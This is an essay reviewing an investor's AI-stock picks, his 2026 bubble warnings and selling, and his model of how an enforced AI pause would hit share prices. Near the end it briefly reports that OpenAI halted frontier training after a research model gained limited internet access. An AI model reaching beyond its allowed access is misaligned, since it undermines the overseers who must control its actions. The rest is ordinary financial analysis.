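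McCluskey judged Microsoft by how much it could gain from OpenAI. Microsoft had a $1 billion stake, and OpenAI's unusual structure seemed to cap the profit on it at 100 times the investment, or $100 billion. That came to $13.40 for each of Microsoft's roughly 7.46 billion shares. The stock cost about $240 at the time, so even this best case would have added less than 6% to its value.

McCluskey's arithmetic was right, but Microsoft's investment grew beyond $1 billion. He had noted that Microsoft might invest more, and less than a month later it announced a much larger investment. By October 2025 it had committed about $13 billion. OpenAI then reorganised, removing the cap and giving Microsoft about 27% of the company, a holding worth roughly $135 billion. That is about $18 per Microsoft share, more than his best case of $13.40. It is still small compared with Microsoft's stock price, so his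 broader conclusion that OpenAI would give Microsoft only a modest boost held up better than his $13.40 figure.

### How the list performed

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, tested the stocks in McCluskey's 2022 post for the site's annual review and found that they returned about 36% in 2024. The S&P 500 returned about 25% that year, including dividends, so the list did better by about 11 percentage points, though Habryka called its return roughly on par with the index.

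Habryka's test is a poor measure of McCluskey's skill, however. Habryka could not get data for six of the stocks, including Samsung. He weighted the rest by market value, so a company worth $2 trillion counted 1,000 times as much as one worth $2 billion. The post mentions Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, and if Habryka included them, they would have outweighed everything else combined. But McCluskey planned only small positions in Microsoft and Amazon. In a comment under the same post, he had called weighting by market value generally bad because it gives the most weight to stocks in bubbles. The test also leaves out 2023, the first year when McCluskey's advice could have made money.

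A better-known set of picks comes from *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue between Habryka, the biotech investor Will Eden, the former trader Zvi Mowshowitz and Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance. Habryka asked the others about McCluskey's list. Kreutter thought it looked solid but disagreed with leaving out TSMC, which McCluskey later described as risky for military reasons. Mowshowitz also avoided TSMC, because of the risk of conflict over Taiwan, but thought Nvidia looked cheap. Eden recommended broad index funds, since any huge winner would end up in them.

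Kreutter suggested starting with TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia. A later review in the comments put the return on those six at 60% a year, also weighted by market value. McCluskey's post covers all of them except Nvidia and TSMC, which probably account for much of the gap between the two lists' returns. Kreutter had the advantage of choosing most of a year later, after Nvidia issued the May 2023 forecast that set off a fourfold rise in its stock. An AI index fund that Eden mentioned, without having studied its contents, returned only 12% in 2024, so expecting AI to matter did not guarantee a high return.

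McCluskey reported much larger gains in *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (2026). AXT, which benefits from a shortage of indium phosphide, a material datacenters need, was up 70 times. Micron, which makes memory chips, had risen 150% from its low in March. He was considering Micron in 2022, and by December 2025 it was his favourite stock. That month, Micron's forecasts led analysts to raise their estimates of its 2026 earnings by 78%.

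These numbers don't measure how his whole portfolio did. He originally bought only "a few shares" of AXT, because it was trading below book value and had something to do with datacenters. Its 70-fold rise added about 7% to his portfolio if AXT was 0.1% of it, and more than doubled the portfolio if AXT was 2%. Micron's gain is measured from the lowest price of the spring, so someone who owned the stock before it fell to that low made less over the same months. The numbers also leave out losing stocks. Luminar, a lidar company he owned in 2022, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, though he may have sold it long before. Calculating his overall return would require the size and date of every trade, as well as the amount he normally borrows to invest.

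Some of the gains are also weak evidence about who will keep the profits from AI. Trio-Tech, a small semiconductor company he had owned since at least 2022, rose 134% in three trading days on no apparent news. Everspin, a maker of memory chips, rose 408% from its March low, and he saw no news that would explain more than a 40% rise. In 2022 he had called Everspin a long shot with perhaps a 2% chance of a 500-fold return. Rises like these support his prediction that other investors would recognize AI's importance, but they don't show that the companies will earn enough to justify the prices.

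By May 2026 his favourite new purchases were solar stocks. He thought AI was almost certain to increase demand for solar energy, and other investors were not yet treating solar as an AI investment.

### Whether such investing speeds up AI

In 2022, McCluskey was cautious about neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain), partly because he worried about helping to speed up AI. He also thought the technology was too far from the market to invest in easily.

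Whether an investor has any such effect depends on who receives the money. Someone who buys ASML shares on the stock market pays another investor, not ASML. A higher share price can still help a company by letting it raise money more cheaply and pay its staff in more valuable stock. Participants in the LessWrong dialogue thought this effect was negligible for an ordinary investor in a company as rich as Microsoft or Google. They were more concerned about private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where an investment can pay for work that would otherwise not happen.

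By that standard, McCluskey's stake in Fathom Radiant, a private company developing AI hardware, deserves more concern than most of his portfolio. Habryka raised a separate worry that people with a lot of money in AI companies may find it harder to think clearly about slowing AI down. Despite his holdings, McCluskey has bet in prediction markets that governments will pause AI and has given money to the Center for AI Policy.

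## Whether AI stocks are a bubble, and what a pause would do to them

A bubble is a rise in prices well above what later profits can support, followed by a fall. In December 2025 McCluskey wrote on Bayesian Investor that the stock market was in a bubble, though probably not one in AI stocks. He suspected it was in the stocks of large companies in slow-growing industries, and that their investors were too confident that the economy would stay normal.

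His clearest example was Walmart. Its stock had doubled in two years on a modest increase in profit margins, and it traded at more than 40 times yearly earnings. Its sales had grown by only 1% to 6% a year for 15 years. At 40 times earnings, a company earns 2.5% of its share price each year. Buyers may accept that while inflation-protected bonds pay less than 2%, roughly what the bond market then expected for the next 15 years. If AI pushes those yields to 5%, far fewer people will want Walmart at that price.

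He thought banks were also exposed to rising interest rates. If Treasury bills paid 15%, a bank would have to pay at least 10% on deposits to keep its customers, which it could not afford while earning 7% on mortgages and 5% on Treasury bonds. A slower, milder version of this squeeze contributed to the failures of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. McCluskey expected rates to take more than two years to rise enough to burst this bubble.

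McCluskey expected AI stocks to become a bubble, because past booms of this size always had, even when the underlying businesses were sound, as with railways. But warnings about bubbles tend to come early. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned about high stock prices in 1996, and the market more than doubled in a little over three years. McCluskey listed three things that could end the AI boom: rules against most new AI development, a loss of confidence in the labs' profits, and military action in Taiwan. He bet that all three were more than two years away, and that AI stocks would still be above their December 2025 prices after the resulting crash.

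### Why he started selling in April 2026

Five months later, on May 13, 2026, he was less relaxed. He wrote on Bayesian Investor that AI stocks had been "clearly undervalued" until March, while a minority of investors patiently accumulated them, but that buyers had since become impatient and occasionally a little panicky. He found it strange that for several weeks AI had moved the market more than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route.

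The mood reminded McCluskey of the dot-com bubble somewhere between late 1998 and the autumn of 1999. That bubble peaked in March 2000, so by this comparison prices could keep rising for several more months, or for more than a year. His intuition was that a major top was at least two months away, and he wouldn't have been surprised by two more years of rising prices. He expected a bigger bubble than the dot-com one because he thought AI would matter more than the internet did.

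Since April, McCluskey had nevertheless sold more AI stock than he bought. He normally borrows to keep about 130% of his wealth in stocks, after subtracting those he has sold short, but he had cut this to just under 100%. He thought that few AI stocks were overvalued yet, but that the possible gains had shrunk relative to the risks. If the rally continued, he planned to start treating many of them as overvalued that summer.

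This was a modest retreat. McCluskey guessed that his portfolio still had a beta of about 5, meaning that it tends to move five times as far as the market. Taken literally, that beta means a 10% fall in the market would cost him half his money. On May 31 he wrote on Bayesian Investor Blog that he was selling 1% to 2% of his AI stocks a week, because a debate over an AI pause could hurt them within a year. At that pace he would have sold about a fifth to two-fifths of them by late November and kept the rest through the autumn's falls.

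### The case that prices were already too high

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor, looks for four signs of a bubble: overvaluation, widespread talk of a bubble, new money flowing in, and companies selling new shares. In January 2026 he saw all but the share sales and said there was no bubble. By November he put the chance of an AI bubble at 70%, according to Lichtenberg's *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (2026). So Lamont thought stocks were expensive while McCluskey considered AI stocks clearly undervalued.

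Lamont treats executives as the "smart money", since they know their companies better than outsiders do. If they are selling shares, the price may be too high. By his count, American companies issued $2.4 trillion more stock than they bought back in the year to November 12. SpaceX, which he counted at its full value when it went public in June, accounts for $2.2 trillion of that. The remaining $192 billion is still a reversal from the previous year, when companies bought back $69 billion more than they issued.

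But a company may also sell shares because it needs money for datacenters, and Lamont said he was unsure which explanation was right. McCluskey's view of AI implies heavy spending on equipment, so he would expect many share sales even at fair prices. Lamont also thought the market "not absurdly overvalued". Part of his case is that long-term real interest rates had risen by about a percentage point in 2026, which makes future profits worth less. McCluskey had expected higher rates to hurt Walmart, but they also hurt AI stocks, whose profits lie further in the future.

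The economist Paul Krugman was more confident. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), he used the Buffett indicator, the total value of American stocks divided by US GDP. At the end of September, the indicator was well above its dot-com peak, and AI companies accounted for most of its rise over the past few years. He chose this measure partly because he did not think he understood the technology or the markets well enough to forecast AI revenue.

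That choice leaves out the point on which Krugman and McCluskey disagree. If stocks are worth twice GDP, and GDP then grows by 10% a year for five years, today's prices are only about 1.2 times the new GDP. Krugman accepts that fast growth would make the ratio of stock prices to GDP look less alarming, and that AI may shift income from workers to owners. But he argues that today's leading AI companies may not collect the profits, because cheap Chinese models and other competitors prevent lasting monopolies. McCluskey made a similar case against the AI labs in 2024, but in 2025 he came to think they could earn large profits from startups of their own. He still put most of his money into chipmakers and other companies that help build datacenters.

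The strategist Dhaval Joshi doubts that chipmakers can keep their current profits. In Lichtenberg's *There isn’t just one AI bubble, strategist says* (2026), he describes a "profit margin bubble" in which chipmakers look reasonably priced only because a shortage has made their earnings unusually high. If more factories open and earnings fall by three-quarters, a share priced at 15 times earnings will, at the same price, trade at 60 times. This is a serious objection to McCluskey's favourite investments, and it applies even if AI works well for its users.

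### How AI stocks fared from May to December

The S&P 500 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq composite both closed at record highs on the day of McCluskey's bubble post, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 5/13/2026* (2026). The December figures below come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq composite |
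|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 6,845.50 | 23,241.99 |
| May 13, 2026 | 7,444.25 | 26,402.34 |
| November 20, 2026 | 6,910.39 | 22,617.73 |
| December 4, 2026 | 7,297.07 | 24,186.78 |

Chip stocks kept rising until June 22. Over the next month, a fund of 30 chip companies fell 20% and Micron fell nearly 30%, according to Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade*. The fund was still up 66% for the year. Forty days before the June 22 peak, McCluskey had put a major top at least two months away. If that peak proves to be the final one for chipmakers, it came about three weeks earlier than he forecast. Nvidia, however, did not reach its record until October 6.

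The autumn drop was worse. On November 5, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, investors worried that new rules would slow datacenter construction, and an index of chip stocks fell as much as 11.2%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also gives an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the US datacenter capacity expected to open in 2028. McCluskey had warned in May that politics could hurt AI stocks within a year, but he was thinking of limits on training AI. Investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

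By November 20 the Nasdaq was 14% below its May 13 level, and Nvidia was about 48% below its record, according to 이's *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심* (2026). Nvidia also hit its lowest price in a year, which put it below its price in December 2025, when McCluskey bet that AI stocks would stay above their prices at the time. Investors were openly doubting the profits from AI after 11 months, while he had allowed two years or more. If this was the crash he had in mind, he was wrong about its date and, for the largest AI stock, its depth.

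McCluskey could reply that the fall was only a correction. In May he predicted that before a major top there would be one to three more falls about as large as two that Amazon's stock had during the dot-com boom, of 45% and 51.5%. Nvidia's 48% fall fits that description. But Krugman points out that the dot-com bust began with a fall about as large as this one, followed by a period of stability, and eventually took the Nasdaq down 70%. McCluskey's reading would look more likely than Krugman's if AI stocks set new records, and less likely if they went into a long slide.

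AI stocks partly recovered after November 20 but fell again on December 4, after reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Oracle, a hyperscaler, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell that day, even with the ten-year Treasury yield at about 5%. So far, AI stocks have done worse than the slow-growing companies McCluskey considered the likelier bubble, though he had allowed more than two years for that bubble to burst.

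McCluskey's decision to sell looks better than his timetable. Anyone who sold a Nasdaq fund on May 13 had avoided an 8% loss by December 4. By the autumn institutions were selling too, though he had expected more investors to keep discovering AI. Fund managers surveyed by Bank of America in November had made their largest one-month cut in technology stocks since 2006.

### His model of an AI pause

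On May 31 McCluskey published a model of what an enforced pause would do to share prices. He wanted to know how much his investments could lose, and how strongly investors and companies would oppose a pause.

In McCluskey's pause scenario, after job losses and some alarming accidents, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts every datacenter above a certain power. The threshold roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities advance at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Cheaper computing leads people to use existing models more, which partly makes up for the lost spending. After the pause, moderate regulation holds progress to half its unregulated rate.

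| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| AI labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

McCluskey labels the total as the S&P 500, although it includes labs that were still private. The immediate loss is $20.02 trillion out of $72 trillion, or 27.8%. The four AI sectors lose $4.50, $7.51, $2.07 and $1.74 trillion, a combined $15.82 trillion. That is 79% of the loss, although these sectors make up only about half of the market's value beforehand.

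McCluskey assumes that some of the first drop is temporary and reflects a brief overreaction by investors. This happens partly because brokers will demand cash from people who bought stocks with borrowed money, forcing them to sell. He expects other companies to recover almost completely within a year and to benefit from lower interest rates than they would have without a pause.

The table helps explain why he stopped investing borrowed money. An investor with 130% of their wealth in semiconductor stocks would lose 73% of that wealth at once, while one with 100% would lose 56%. But McCluskey's post does not estimate the probability of the pause, which an investor would need to decide how much to sell.

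### What the result depends on

McCluskey reran the model with different assumptions. The immediate fall in the S&P 500 changed as follows.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new training | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| How fast computing power can grow | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
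| Length of the pause, from one to four years | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| How many easy tasks are left for AI to take on | 27.1% | 28.4% |

The fall is 18.9% if AI is one technology among several and most of its value comes from using existing models, and 35.9% if AI drives most growth and its next uses need new training. Lengthening the pause from one year to four adds only about two percentage points.

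The revenue forecasts help explain why the length of the pause matters so little. AI revenues in 2040 are forecast to be $200 trillion without a pause, which is more than the whole world economy produces today, and $26 trillion with one. The lost revenue from 2028 to 2040 totals about $543 trillion, undiscounted, and less than $2 trillion of that falls in the two years of the pause. Investors in the model are reacting mostly to a smaller AI industry in the 2030s, so a short pause followed by years of regulation costs them almost as much as a long one.

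The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $840 trillion is hard to accept. It is about 23 times what all the AI sectors are worth before the pause, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. McCluskey does not reconcile it with the $15.8 trillion loss in the sector table, which is more plausible. The model puts the present value of the lost revenue at $112 trillion, so a $15.8 trillion loss would make sense if about 14 cents of each dollar of that revenue would have been profit.

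McCluskey's most important assumption is about what investors believe before the pause. He assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, and he presents this mainly as what markets will predict in 2028. Suppose a share is worth $300 if growth takes off and $100 if it doesn't. Investors who think there is an 80% chance of takeoff will pay $260. If a pause halves that chance, the price falls to $180, a loss of 31%. If they had started with a 20% chance, the same halving would lower the price from $140 to $120, a loss of 14%.

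In late 2026, markets were far from expecting 30% growth, since even Lamont's higher real interest rates are much too low for that. McCluskey expects AI to surprise investors in 2027, which would leave them with much more to lose by 2028. If that surprise doesn't come, his model probably overstates the damage from a pause. The model could also understate the damage, because he assumes that prices before the pause are not bubble-like. In May he was preparing for a bubble, and if one is still inflating when a pause arrives, prices could fall further than the lost profits would justify.

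### Growth during a pause, and his bets on one

McCluskey expects growth to stay above 5% a year even during a pause, mainly because of robots. He is moderately confident that AI already has nearly enough general intelligence for robots to transform the economy. The remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs. A pause would slow this a little, but robot makers would no longer compete with AI training for resources. He expects robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause begins by 2027.

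This forecast supports the low end of his range for the stock market, because if existing AI can do so much, less of its value depends on new training. The forecast also assumes that regulators can separate robotics from the research they want to stop. McCluskey allows for some mistakes by including a 15% slowdown in other high-performance computing.

McCluskey thinks a pause is more likely than most people do, and has been modestly bidding up its odds on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money. One question is whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on January 1, 2028, the date his scenario begins. Others cover a pause of at least six months, a pause before AI reaches human level, and a global pause by 2035 if humanity survives. The stakes are small, so his sales of AI stock are better evidence of how seriously he takes the possibility.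 He expects job losses to make many voters favour a strong pause, and the financial losses to create "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken it.

Two AI labs paused some of their work in the autumn of 2026, but on a much smaller scale. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continued. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

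In McCluskey's scenario, every lab must pause for two years, and regulation stays in place afterwards. A company that stops alone for a few weeks can resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors can keep buying chips in the meantime. Nvidia reached its record five days after OpenAI's pause ended. The day after Amodei's announcement, the Nasdaq rose 1.3% and AI stocks led the gains, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Other news was moving prices both times, but investors evidently did not expect either pause to become the one he modelled.
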